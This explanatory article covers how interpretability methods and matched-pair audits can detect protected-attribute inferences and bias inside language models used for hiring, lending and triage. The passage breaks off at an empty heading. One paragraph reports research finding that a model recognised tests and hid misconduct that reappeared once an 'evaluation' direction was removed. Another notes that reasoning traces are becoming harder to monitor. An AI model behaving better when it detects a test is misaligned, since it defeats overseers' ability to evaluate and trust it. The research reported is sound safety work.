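# Examining the Internal Inferences Behind Automated Decisions, and Whether Bias Can Be Found There

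## How a model turns an application into a decision

Employers, lenders and hospitals use software to help decide whom to interview, whose loan to approve and which patient to see first. Some of this software consists of short formulas, and some runs on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in a person's file as ordinary text and produces a recommendation as text. In between, it computes conclusions about the person that may not appear in either the file or the recommendation. For example, from a résumé that never mentions sex or age, a model may infer that the applicant is a woman of about fifty.

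Law and company policy often forbid basing a decision on certain characteristics, such as race or sex, which are called protected attributes. A model that infers a protected attribute and uses it in a decision can discriminate even if the application never mentions that attribute. Researchers in the young field of mechanistic interpretability have developed ways to read such inferences from a model's internals and test their effects. Whether these methods can show that a particular system does or doesn't rely on a biased inference depends on how the system gets from the application to the decision.

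### From text to "yes" or "no"

Suppose a firm hiring a bookkeeper pastes each résumé into a prompt, the text that a language model receives, and ends the prompt with "Should we interview this applicant? Answer yes or no:". One résumé, from J. Moreno, lists six years of ledger work, an accounting certificate and the captaincy of a women's rugby team.

A small program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "bookkeeper" might become "book" and "keeper". A one-page résumé yields several hundred tokens. The model then looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token in a table. In a large model, each list has thousands of numbers. At this stage, "captain" gets the same list whether the captain leads a rugby team or a ship.

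The model then processes the tokens through a stack of layers, typically several dozen. At each token position it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that list, computes something and adds the result back in. One part of a layer, attention, brings in information from earlier positions. Another part, a feed-forward network, works on the numbers at a single position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes the residual stream as a shared memory. At the first layer it holds little more than the identity of the current token, and later layers add more information. Halfway through the layers, the numbers at the position of "team" can reflect that this is a women's team and that the applicant captained it. An activation is the list of numbers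 at one layer and one position, for one input.

The answer comes from the last position, the one that holds the final colon. By then attention has carried there whatever the earlier positions contribute. After the top layer the model multiplies the activation at that position by a fixed matrix, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary, "yes" and "no" among them. The gap between those two scores is the decision margin:

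decision margin = score for "yes" − score for "no"

Suppose "yes" scores 15.2 and "no" scores 14.8, a margin of 0.4. The odds of "yes" over "no" equal e raised to the power of the margin, here about 1.5 to 1, or a 60 per cent chance of "yes" and 40 per cent of "no". If something in the résumé lowered the margin by 0.8, the percentages would be reversed, and a system that always takes the more likely word would reject J. Moreno. An applicant with a margin of 6 would still get the interview after losing the same 0.8.

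Many current systems write out a chain of thought, some paragraphs of reasoning, before the answer. The model still produces one token at a time, appending each to the text before running again. Only some of its intermediate conclusions appear in the chain of thought.

All of this comes from training, which adjusted the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes. No programmer wrote the rules, and nothing in the result is labeled. Someone running the model on their own computer can print every activation that J. Moreno's résumé produces and still not know which numbers, if any, represent "woman".

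### Why researchers look for directions

Researchers usually treat an activation as a point in space, so an activation with 5,000 numbers is a point in 5,000 dimensions. Their working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, illustrates this with three neurons, each of which supplies one number in the activation. A researcher runs the model on various texts about cats and averages the activations to get 0.8, 0 and 0.35. The line from zero to that point is the cat direction, and the researcher can measure how far any new activation lies along it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares these directions to sliders, with each input setting thousands of them at once.

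The mechanics of a model give us reason to expect it to store concepts as directions. Each part of a layer takes in the residual stream through weighted sums, and a weighted sum measures how far a point lies along some direction. Every later layer can therefore access a concept stored this way with one simple operation. Spaces with thousands of dimensions also have room for vastly more directions at nearly right angles than they have dimensions, so a model can keep many concepts apart. The simplest way to get a gender direction is to average the activations for women's résumés, average those for men's, and subtract one average from the other, which gives a difference vector.

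It is less clear how far the assumption holds, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shows. The idea became popular with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. In these embeddings, "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". One well-known set of embeddings solved 75 per cent of such analogies on one test and under 30 per cent on a larger one. The strong version of the hypothesis is that networks represent all their concepts as directions, but researchers have found counterexamples, such as the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, has plenty of support, including for gender and political leaning. Lee and colleagues argue that the weak version is too loose to refute, and that such a claim is definite only when it specifies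 the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the test data.

A probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a model's activations, can perform badly because its categories don't match the model's. In a small model trained on records of Othello games, probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 per cent. The model kept track of the board relative to the player. Probes for the census categories of race might likewise do badly on a model that groups people differently, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model infers nothing about race. Studies have also used "gender" to mean different things. One tested whether masculine nouns such as "king" turn into feminine ones, and another looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. A direction found in either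 study may not match how a model represents gender when it reads résumés.

### What makes something an internal inference

An internal inference is a conclusion that the model computes from its input and holds in its activations, whether or not the model states it. A conclusion qualifies if it passes three tests: it is not stated in the input, so the model must have worked it out; later steps can read it; and changing it, while leaving the rest of the activation alone, changes an answer.

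Anthropic's researchers published a clear example in July 2026. They gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which it completes with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found it in the model's middle layers using the Jacobian lens (J-lens), a tool that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. They then replaced the spider component of the activations with the corresponding component for "ant", changed nothing else, and ran the remaining layers. The top answer changed from 8 to 6.

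The researchers had to make the swap because finding the word inside the model doesn't show that the model uses it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, compares a word that plays no part in the answer to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Another objection is that the pattern for "spider" might contain a trace of "8", so that replacing it with the pattern for "ant" simply inserted a "6". The researchers checked this by swapping the answers directly and comparing the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swaps of intermediate words such as "spider" took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent, as one would expect if the model identifies the animal before working out the number of legs.

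The result for spiders and ants could be luck, so *Verbalizable Representations* also reports swaps on 50 two-step factual prompts, with each replacement concept drawn at random from the same category. The swap produced the matching new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of three models, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is good evidence that such intermediate steps are common and affect the answer. The many failures are ambiguous, because the model may have reached its answer by another route or the tool may have captured only part of the concept.

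Another experiment bears more directly on hiring. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then answered French when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, although "Spanish" had appeared in the activations about as often for this task as for the others. The same conclusion can therefore affect one answer and not another. For example, a model's conclusion that J. Moreno is a woman might determine the pronoun in a rejection letter without affecting the decision itself. Finding an attribute in the activations shows that the model encodes it, but the model uses the attribute only if it changes actual decisions.

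Most of the inferences a hiring model makes will be unobjectionable. For example, a model might infer from six years of ledger work that an applicant understands double-entry accounts, even if the résumé doesn't state it, and a firm hiring a bookkeeper would welcome that inference.

Scholars disagree about whether steps like these count as reasoning. John Searle, and later Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, argued that such systems lack understanding, and Murray Shanahan has argued against ascribing beliefs to current language models. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes avoiding this dispute by using "generalized" attitudes, which represent the world and help explain behaviour without requiring a mind, so that even a thermostat has them. The number of legs changes from eight to six whichever side is right. Chalmers also distinguishes between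 representing a fact and having a goal, which matters for lending. A system may represent the fact that lenders often turn down members of some group, or it may have the goal of turning them down. Finding only the group and "denied" in the activations would not show which of these is the case.

### Which systems have inferences to examine

Many credit and risk scores are calculated without any intermediate conclusions about the applicant. A traditional credit scorecard assigns points for inputs such as income and years at the same address, then adds them up, so it has no step at which it could infer race. Such a scorecard can still discriminate, for instance by assigning points for a postcode that stands in for race, but a reviewer finds that by reading the points and comparing outcomes. Scores that add up hundreds of small decision trees are harder to understand, though each tree works from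 the raw inputs and stores no conclusion for the others to use.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rest on readable models. She wrote that on tables of meaningful data, these models are often about as accurate as opaque ones. She also argued that an after-the-fact explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself. One of her examples is a set of three rules that predicts rearrest from age, sex and prior offences about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. Anyone can see that the rules use sex and object to it. The argument is weaker for free text, such as a résumé or a patient's own description of chest pain, because nobody has a short list of rules that can process it, and firms use language models for these tasks.

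LIME and SHAP are the standard tools for explaining the outputs of any kind of opaque model. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one application, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula's weights show which inputs mattered for applications similar to this one. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output, and divides it among the inputs. It credits each input with its average effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Chalmers classifies work on inputs and outputs as behavioural rather than mechanistic interpretability.

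Neither tool examines the model's internal computation. For J. Moreno's application, SHAP might attribute a 0.5 drop in the margin to the word "women's". This is useful, but it doesn't show whether the model inferred that the applicant is a woman or responded to something else about the phrase. The problem is worse when there are many weak cues. If a first name, a sports team and a college each hint at the same conclusion, the tool divides the effect among three inputs that each look harmless, even though a single inference later in the model may account for all of it.

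Examining a model's internal inferences requires access to its activations, which in practice means having its weights. Researchers outside the large companies therefore work mostly on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. A firm that rents a commercial model over the internet ordinarily gets its answers but not its activations.

### A field that lowered its sights

Chalmers traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to work by Chris Olah and colleagues around 2020 on circuits, which are small chains of computation inside a network. People now use the term for almost any study of a model's internals, and "white-box" or "inner" interpretability mean much the same. Anthropic's researchers have published their work in the field on the Transformer Circuits Thread website since 2021. Google DeepMind, several universities, the start-up Goodfire and the non-profit laboratory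 Transluce also have teams working on it.

Researchers originally hoped to explain neural networks completely. According to Astral Codex Ten, they first looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts, gave that up, and in 2023 turned to features, which are combinations of neurons that each seemed to carry one concept. To find features, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a few active features from a very large set. Anthropic's 2024 catalogue for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, about 100 of which were active at a time. Chalmers notes that just under half seemed interpretable when Claude itself did the interpreting, and that only a little over half of London's boroughs had their own feature. Because such a catalogue is incomplete, an auditor who finds no feature for ethnicity in it has little evidence that the model doesn't represent ethnicity.

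Later results were disappointing. Teams that mapped the same model got different maps, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" turned out to respond to vaguely religious text in general, or to text with no visible connection. On 1 December 2025 the Google DeepMind team announced a change of course in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that near-complete reverse engineering still felt far out of reach and that they would judge methods by whether they solve practical tasks, though they did not say that others should stop trying.

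Nanda and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misconduct on the company's existing tests, largely because it had become good at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for "this is an evaluation" from the model's activations, misconduct reappeared at a rate of about 8 per cent. They had found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders, a more elaborate method, did no better. Nanda and colleagues conclude that autoencoders help when researchers don't know what to look for, but that researchers with a definite target do better to build a data set around it. Someone who suspects that a lender's model infers race has a definite target.

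Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved the same way, according to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). Over the preceding year, it shifted from seeking a full understanding of networks to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that the written reasoning of AI models is becoming a poorer guide to what they compute. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a firm screened résumés with such a model, the reasons on file would cover less of what went into each "yes" or "no".

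## What would count as bias inside a model

Suppose an auditor looks inside the model that screened J. Moreno's résumé and finds a direction that separates women's applications from men's. The auditor might report this as bias, even if the model uses the direction only to choose pronouns in its letters. People use the word "bias" for at least five findings about a model, and they disagree about which of them are faults.

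### Five findings that people call bias

The weakest evidence of bias is a finding that the model encodes a protected attribute. This is rarely a fault in itself, because a model that couldn't recognize gender couldn't follow some ordinary sentences. To work out who was late in "Maria phoned John because she was running late", a reader has to know that Maria is usually a woman's name.

A model's ability to recognize a group can also be separated, at least partly, from its tendency to stereotype that group. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) had Google's open-weight model Gemma-2-9B label names by gender and race, with 87 per cent accuracy for gender and 95 per cent for race. They also had it label professions by gender and race, where no label is correct. When they switched off selected features, the model's profession labels became less stereotyped, and it labeled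 names as accurately as before.

A model that encodes race less can be more biased. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after the training that makes a model helpful and inoffensive. The training cut the model's agreement with openly racist statements from about 50 per cent to 8. But when the task was to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", the trained version gave "black" the negative word 91 per cent of the time, up from 64 per cent before training. An unbiased model would do so half the time. In a smaller Llama 3, the researchers found that the trained version represented "black" and "white" in these prompts as colours. When they inserted activations from a prompt that was plainly about race, the biased pairings fell from 97 to 71 per cent. Their explanation is that the model's learned caution applies only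 when it represents the prompt as being about race. Pairing words is very different from hiring, but the result is evidence against treating the absence of race from a model's activations as proof of fairness.

A model may also associate the attribute with evaluative ideas, linking one group to crime and another to warmth. *Aligned but Blind* shows one such link in a model's answers, and *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports that internal features related to harmful stereotypes respond unevenly to cues of race and ethnicity. Such links can do harm without affecting any decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a study in which searches for Black-sounding first names were 25 per cent more likely to bring up a result about an arrest record. Scholars call this representational harm, to distinguish it from harms such as being denied a job or a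 loan.

Most people take bias inside a model to mean that it uses a protected attribute in its decisions. The attribute may instead be latent, changing decisions only when someone alters the model's internals or the conditions in which it runs. A model may also use a proxy in place of the attribute. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use as an intermediate computation that is strongly associated with a protected class and influences the output.

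Which of these is wrong depends on why discrimination is wrong. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, sets out six accounts. In three of them, basing a decision on a trait is wrong because the trait is irrelevant, because it is too coarse a generalization, or because the person can't control it. On these accounts, nothing is wrong until the attribute changes a decision. A fourth account, compounding injustice, is that a decision makes people suffer again for an earlier wrong. It also requires a decision, but one based on a proxy or even on honest qualifications would be enough.

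The other two accounts are harder to apply to a model. On one, bias is wrong because it involves prejudice, the belief that a group is inferior. A stored link between a group and crime might qualify, if a model can have beliefs about people at all. On the other, bias is wrong because a decision can show disrespect through what it communicates about a group's standing, so a link that never affects an output would not count.

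### Four toy screeners

Four small screening programs illustrate the differences. Let q be an applicant's qualification and g the group the program infers from the applicant's name, either +1 or −1. Applicants who score above zero get an interview. Screener A scores q − 1. Screener B scores q + 0.5g − 1. Screener C adds 0.5g at one step and subtracts it at a later one. Screener D scores q + 0.5p − 1, where p is +1 for members of a certain club and −1 for everyone else. Suppose 80 per cent of the +1 group and 20 per cent of the −1 group belong to the club.

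The table gives the results for applicants who all have q = 1.2.

| Screener | Score | Effect of changing only the name | Share interviewed, +1 group and −1 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 for everyone | none | 100% and 100% |
| B | 0.7 if g = +1, −0.3 if g = −1 | 1.0 | 100% and 0% |
| C | 0.2 for everyone | none | 100% and 100% |
| D | 0.7 for members, −0.3 for others | none | 80% and 20% |

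An outside test uses only applications and decisions. A matched-pair test, which compares applications identical except for the name, catches only B. It can miss even B, which treats the groups differently only when q lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If an auditor sends only excellent applications, with q = 2, everyone gets an interview. Comparing interview rates by group catches D as well. No outside test on these applicants can tell A from C.

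An inside test reads and edits the intermediate values. A contains no g, but in B the auditor finds g, flips it and sees the score change by 1.0, which confirms that B uses the group.

With C, the result depends on where the auditor makes the edit. Flipping g before either step changes nothing. If the auditor removes the 0.5g between the two steps, the later subtraction still happens, and the scores become −0.3 for the +1 group and 0.7 for the −1 group. If the auditor blocks the subtraction instead, they become 0.7 and −0.3. An edit that reaches only one of the two steps makes C look biased in one direction or the other, although every applicant in ordinary use gets 0.2. The edits do show that C treats the groups equally only because of the second step. If some unusual wording of the prompt stopped the subtraction, C would behave exactly like B.

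D never computes the group. Yet a probe trained to predict g from D's intermediate values would be right 80 per cent of the time by using club membership, if the groups are of equal size. An auditor who relied only on the probe would wrongly report that D infers the group. Suppose a version of B gets g from the club instead of the name. Someone who can only edit applications couldn't tell it from D, because adding the club to an application raises the score in both. An auditor who can change the programs' internal values could change club membership while holding any inferred group fixed, and then only D's score would change.

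Even then, the auditor doesn't know whether D is doing anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several tests of when a neutral trait counts as a proxy. One is statistical fit, or how closely the trait and the group overlap. This test is hard to apply to an algorithm that marks down graduates of certain women's colleges, because nearly all those graduates are women, but most women didn't graduate from those colleges. In 1979 the US Supreme Court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, although almost all veterans were men, partly because the non-veterans included both sexes.

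Another test is whether the trait predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the group. In D's case, the firm could check whether club members do the job better than non-members within the same group. This requires job performance records, which can't be obtained by examining D's internals. Datta and colleagues leave this step out of their method. Their software finds proxy uses, and a "normative judgment oracle", in practice a human expert, decides which are acceptable.

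### Unequal treatment and unequal outcome

Screener B treats people unequally, since group membership itself changes the decision. Screener D produces unequal outcomes for the groups even though its score ignores group membership. American law has roughly parallel categories, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give the classic example of disparate impact. From 1955 the Duke Power Company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which shut out many Black employees. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against the company because the diploma had little to do with the work. The same disparity would have been legal if the work had required a diploma.

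Even A can produce an unequal outcome. If the typical q is 1.2 in one group and 0.9 in the other, perhaps because the second group went to poorer schools, A gives typical scores of 0.2 and −0.1.

A model's internals are mainly relevant to unequal treatment, which depends on what causes the decision inside the model. Unequal outcomes depend on who applies, what their records look like and whether the criteria fit the job, and the activations don't contain this information. Internals may still help explain an outcome gap that someone has already measured. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three sources of such a gap: the model uses the protected attribute directly, it picks up the difference from another attribute that it generated, or it responds to background facts that correlate with the protected attribute. Suppose a model first summarizes J. Moreno's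 résumé, describing her as "supportive" where it would call a man "decisive", and then bases its decision on the summary. Her sex would affect the decision through the adjective.

Equal outcomes can also hide unequal treatment. Datta and colleagues imagine a bank that offers loans in postcodes it identifies as mostly white. To mask the pattern, it also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and are less likely to accept. Loan offers then no longer correlate with race, but a step in the program still predicts race from the postcode and uses the result. Finding that step requires access to the program.

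### When using the attribute is right

Suppose women clear a sedative more slowly than men, so they need a smaller dose. A hospital model that ignored sex would overdose women, and the better model would work like screener B. By the standards used in much of the research on bias, the better model would score worse for this. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assumed a fair model treats groups identically.

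Corbett-Davies and Goel use an example from criminal justice to argue for considering protected attributes. Women typically go on to commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar records, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates the danger women pose and can lead to harsher treatment. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason. Corbett-Davies and Goel think decision-makers should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected traits if they help, and treat people of similar risk alike.

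The weak point in this proposal, as they acknowledge, is the records. Black people are often arrested at higher rates than white people who commit the same minor offences, so a score that predicts arrests accurately will overstate Black people's risk of offending. Another objection is that sex is a crude measure when a better one is available. A fire service can give every applicant a strength test instead of turning women away, and a hospital that can measure the drug in a patient's blood has less reason to go by sex.

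So after finding that a model uses an attribute, we still have to judge whether the attribute is relevant. Shan and Mueller build this judgment into their definition, which says a feature should have no effect on a task to which it is causally irrelevant and should keep its effect where it is relevant. For a sedative, pharmacology determines which attributes are relevant.

A correction in favour of a disadvantaged group is harder to judge, because people who agree on the facts still disagree about it. Suppose former managers rated women 0.4 too low, so that a woman whose true qualification is 1.2 applies with a q of 0.8. Screener A gives her −0.2 and gives an equally able man 0.2. A screener that adds 0.4 for women gives both of them 0.2. An inside test would show that this screener uses sex, as B does. Someone who thinks decisions should never depend on sex will call that a fault, while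 someone who worries about compounding injustice will find the fault in A instead.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, a 2026 paper on people who adapt to the rules that classify them, notes that remedying unequal outcomes often requires rules that take account of group membership. Its solution equalizes error rates and the meaning of a score across groups, but it does so by attaching different consequences to the decisions for different groups, which moves the unequal treatment from the decision to what follows it.

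Language models often treat everyone the same even when group differences matter. One benchmark question from Wang and colleagues is whether there should be an effort to recruit more Black or more white Americans into a given occupation. For college teachers, among whom Black Americans are badly underrepresented, the benchmark counts "Black Americans" as correct, and for some other occupations it counts "neither". Models do poorly on such questions, and researchers have mostly concluded that the models can't tell when group differences matter.

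Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue instead that models default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They had ten models decide whether group membership should matter before answering. This method gave the best score on questions where it should matter in 28 of 40 combinations of model and data set. When they switched off the neurons that responded most to each principle, the models got worse at the corresponding questions. An auditor might therefore be able to find inside a model which rule it is applying, as well as whether it has inferred the group. But the benchmark's answers are contestable, as Wang and colleagues say, so a low score can reflect different values rather than less understanding.

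A model can also have a preference unrelated to any group. For example, a model that grades job applicants' written answers might give longer ones higher marks whatever they contain. The textbook chapter discusses an employer who turns away left-handed applicants, which is arbitrary and irrational but hardly an injustice on the scale of racism. It would become one if employers everywhere rejected left-handed people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman similarly argue that arbitrariness is not a moral wrong in itself but can become one when it shuts people out of an opportunity entirely, as might happen if every lender used the same flawed model. The preference for length is also a problem if people writing in their second language tend to write less. The grader is then a version of screener D, and the auditor must again ask whether length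 is relevant to the job.

### Is an unused association a bias?

Some researchers count skewed associations inside a model as bias by definition. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, follow earlier work in calling such associations "intrinsic bias", regardless of what the model does with them, and unfair results in a task "extrinsic bias". Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, apply the word "bias" to mortgage models that approved Black and white applicants equally but still represented race internally. *Algorithmic Bias*, an encyclopedia entry by Birhane (2026), defines the term by a system's performance and outcomes, which excludes associations the model doesn't use.

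The most direct test suggests that strong associations don't reliably lead to biased decisions, so the choice of word matters. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with wealthy families. For each surname, the models divided 100 points among universities or schools of differing status. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave high-status options 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. The models then scored invented candidates for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid, with only the surname varying, and Gemini's scores differed by 0.01 of a point. In five of the eight models, the effect on scores was small enough to meet a standard for practical equivalence fixed in advance. Across models, the strength of the association barely predicted the size of the decision gap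 (a correlation of 0.20, far from statistical significance).

Eight models is a small sample for a correlation, and where hardly any model shows a decision gap, the association has little to predict. X also measured answers to forced questions, not activations. But *Bias in Language Models* (2024) provides similar evidence. It compared seven models on abstract bias tests and on realistic writing tasks, such as bedtime stories, and found that the same model was least biased on both no more often than expected by chance.

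The best evidence on the other side comes from Arzaghi and colleagues, who retrained three open models to be about equally likely to answer "women" or "men" to questions like "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" Decisions in later tasks, including credit, then became fairer in most settings. Retraining may have changed more than the associations, so this doesn't prove that the associations caused the unfairness. Both results can still be right, because X gave finished chat models clear evidence about each candidate, while Arzaghi and colleagues built classifiers on top of their models. Further training on lending or employment records can make a previously unused association useful.

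The strongest argument for judging by outcomes alone is that only decisions help or hurt applicants. If a model rejects J. Moreno, unbiased activations don't help her, and an unpleasant association that affects no one does her no harm. Outcome tests also work on rented models and human managers, which auditors can't look inside. Trying to fix a model's internals can even make its outcomes worse. *Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations and recommendations of language models that recommend films, books and games when only the user's stated gender, age or race changed. Steering that shrank the internal difference as much as eightfold made the recommendations differ more in every condition tested. The internal difference was a doubtful target anyway, since a prompt containing "woman" and one containing "man" are bound to produce different activations.

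But an outcome test covers only the conditions in which someone ran it. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five current models for decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage, varying only the applicants' names. No difference between groups survived statistical correction. This is good news about those models, but as they write, "An audit certifies the interface and wording it tests." They could rule out a penalty in hiring rankings as large as one that an earlier study had reported, but they couldn't do the same for lending or triage. Names were also their only cue to race, so the result doesn't cover applicants who write in a dialect. Screener C would pass the same audit until something interfered with its second step.

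Inside tests have the same limitation, since an auditor who edits C while it processes one prompt learns only what C does with that prompt. The fact that someone can make a model discriminate by rewriting its activations is also a weak complaint against it, because no applicant will be able to do that. The complaint is much stronger if an ordinary change, such as a reworded instruction or new training data, has the same effect. An auditor who finds C's two cancelling steps should therefore look for wordings that might stop the steps from cancelling, and repeat the outcome test with those wordings.

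## Testing the decisions and the reasons the model gives

An auditor should test a hiring model's decisions before looking inside it. If matched applicants get the same verdicts, there may be no unequal treatment to explain, at least under the test's conditions. If the verdicts differ, the auditor learns the size of the gap and which résumés produced it, and can examine the model's activations on those résumés first. Anyone who later edits the model to remove an inference will need a measurement from before the edit to tell whether the edit worked.

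### Building matched pairs

Economists developed the method to study human employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Those with distinctively white names got 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) put language models in the employers' place. They wrote four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real job postings, which gave 24,024 pairs for each of fourteen models. The applicants in each pair had the same schooling, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name.

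To audit the bookkeeping firm's screener in this way, an auditor would give the model each résumé twice, for example once from "Julia Moreno" and once from "James Moreno". The rest of the résumé has to fit both names. J. Moreno's lists the captaincy of a women's rugby team, so the auditor must either delete that line or change "women's" to "men's" along with the name. Either change makes the test less realistic. *PopResume* (2026) objects more generally that putting a protected attribute into a résumé by hand breaks the attribute's natural links with the rest of the résumé. Women and men differ on average in the sports, schools and career breaks they list, and a name swap doesn't measure the effect of those differences.

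A name audit also does not cover applicants whose names the firm has removed. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) left names out of 100 résumés in Singapore and varied the languages, hobbies and volunteering to signal four ethnicities and two genders, making 4,000 versions. The models favoured the details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

Every name should also appear on every résumé. Vohra and Ravikiran accidentally broke this rule in a side experiment with reworded prompts, where Black names appeared more often on weaker applications. Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but the difference fell to 0.01 when the researchers compared ratings of the same applications.

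The auditor should ask the model for a one-word answer, because a paragraph of qualified praise is hard to count as a yes or a no. Gao and colleagues told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no", and always took its most likely word instead of picking at random among likely ones. Where the model's scores are available, the auditor should also record the decision margin, because a name can lower the margin without changing the answer.

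### Counting the verdicts that differ

Suppose the auditor runs 1,500 pairs and gets these results.

| | Woman's name: yes | Woman's name: no |
|---|---|---|
| Man's name: yes | 620 | 42 |
| Man's name: no | 18 | 820 |

The model selects 662 of the men (44.1 per cent) and 638 of the women (42.5 per cent) for interview, a gap of 1.6 percentage points. The whole gap comes from the 60 pairs in which the decisions differ. The model selects only the man in 42 of these pairs and only the woman in 18, and (42 − 18) / 1,500 = 0.016. The other 1,440 pairs add equally to both totals.

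A model that ignored gender could still produce a split of 42 to 18 by luck. If the name made no systematic difference, each of the 60 pairs would be as likely to favour the woman as the man, like a coin toss. Sixty tosses give 30 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.9, so 42 is 3.1 standard deviations from what we'd expect. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired verdicts, uses the square of that distance:

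(42 − 18)² / (42 + 18) = 576 / 60 = 9.6

Chance alone would produce a value this large in about one audit in 500 (p ≈ 0.002). Gao and colleagues use a more cautious version of the test that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 8.8 (p ≈ 0.003). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap is about 0.6 to 2.6 points.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the auditor had sent 1,500 men's résumés and 1,500 unrelated women's résumés and found the same two interview rates, the margin of error would have been about 3.5 points either way, so the 1.6-point gap would have looked like noise.

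The gap also understates how often the name mattered. Here 4 per cent of résumés got a different verdict under the other name. If those changes had split 30 to 30, the gap and McNemar's statistic would both be zero, but the name might still be deciding the outcome for 4 per cent of applicants. The auditor can estimate how much of this is random variation by submitting identical copies of each résumé and counting how often the verdicts disagree. In Gao and colleagues' data, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B gave different verdicts in 15 per cent of pairs, while its overall gap was 3 points.

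The coin-toss reasoning assumes that the pairs are independent. Four pairs built from one job posting aren't, since one odd posting could make the verdicts differ in all four. Gao and colleagues therefore recomputed their intervals by resampling whole postings, and their conclusions held. They also ran the test on fourteen models, and the more tests someone runs, the more likely it is that one of them will give a small p by chance. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With fourteen tests the threshold is 0.0036, and two of their results on race lost significance. The p of 0.002 in the example would still be significant with fourteen tests but not with 36, where the threshold is 0.0014.

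GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points, more than the human employers did in Kline's study. None of the thirteen later models did so. Seven favoured Black names even after the correction, by 0.6 to 3 points, and most of the later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that companies at first went too far in training bias out of their models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender.

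### Gaps that appear when the prompt looks like real work

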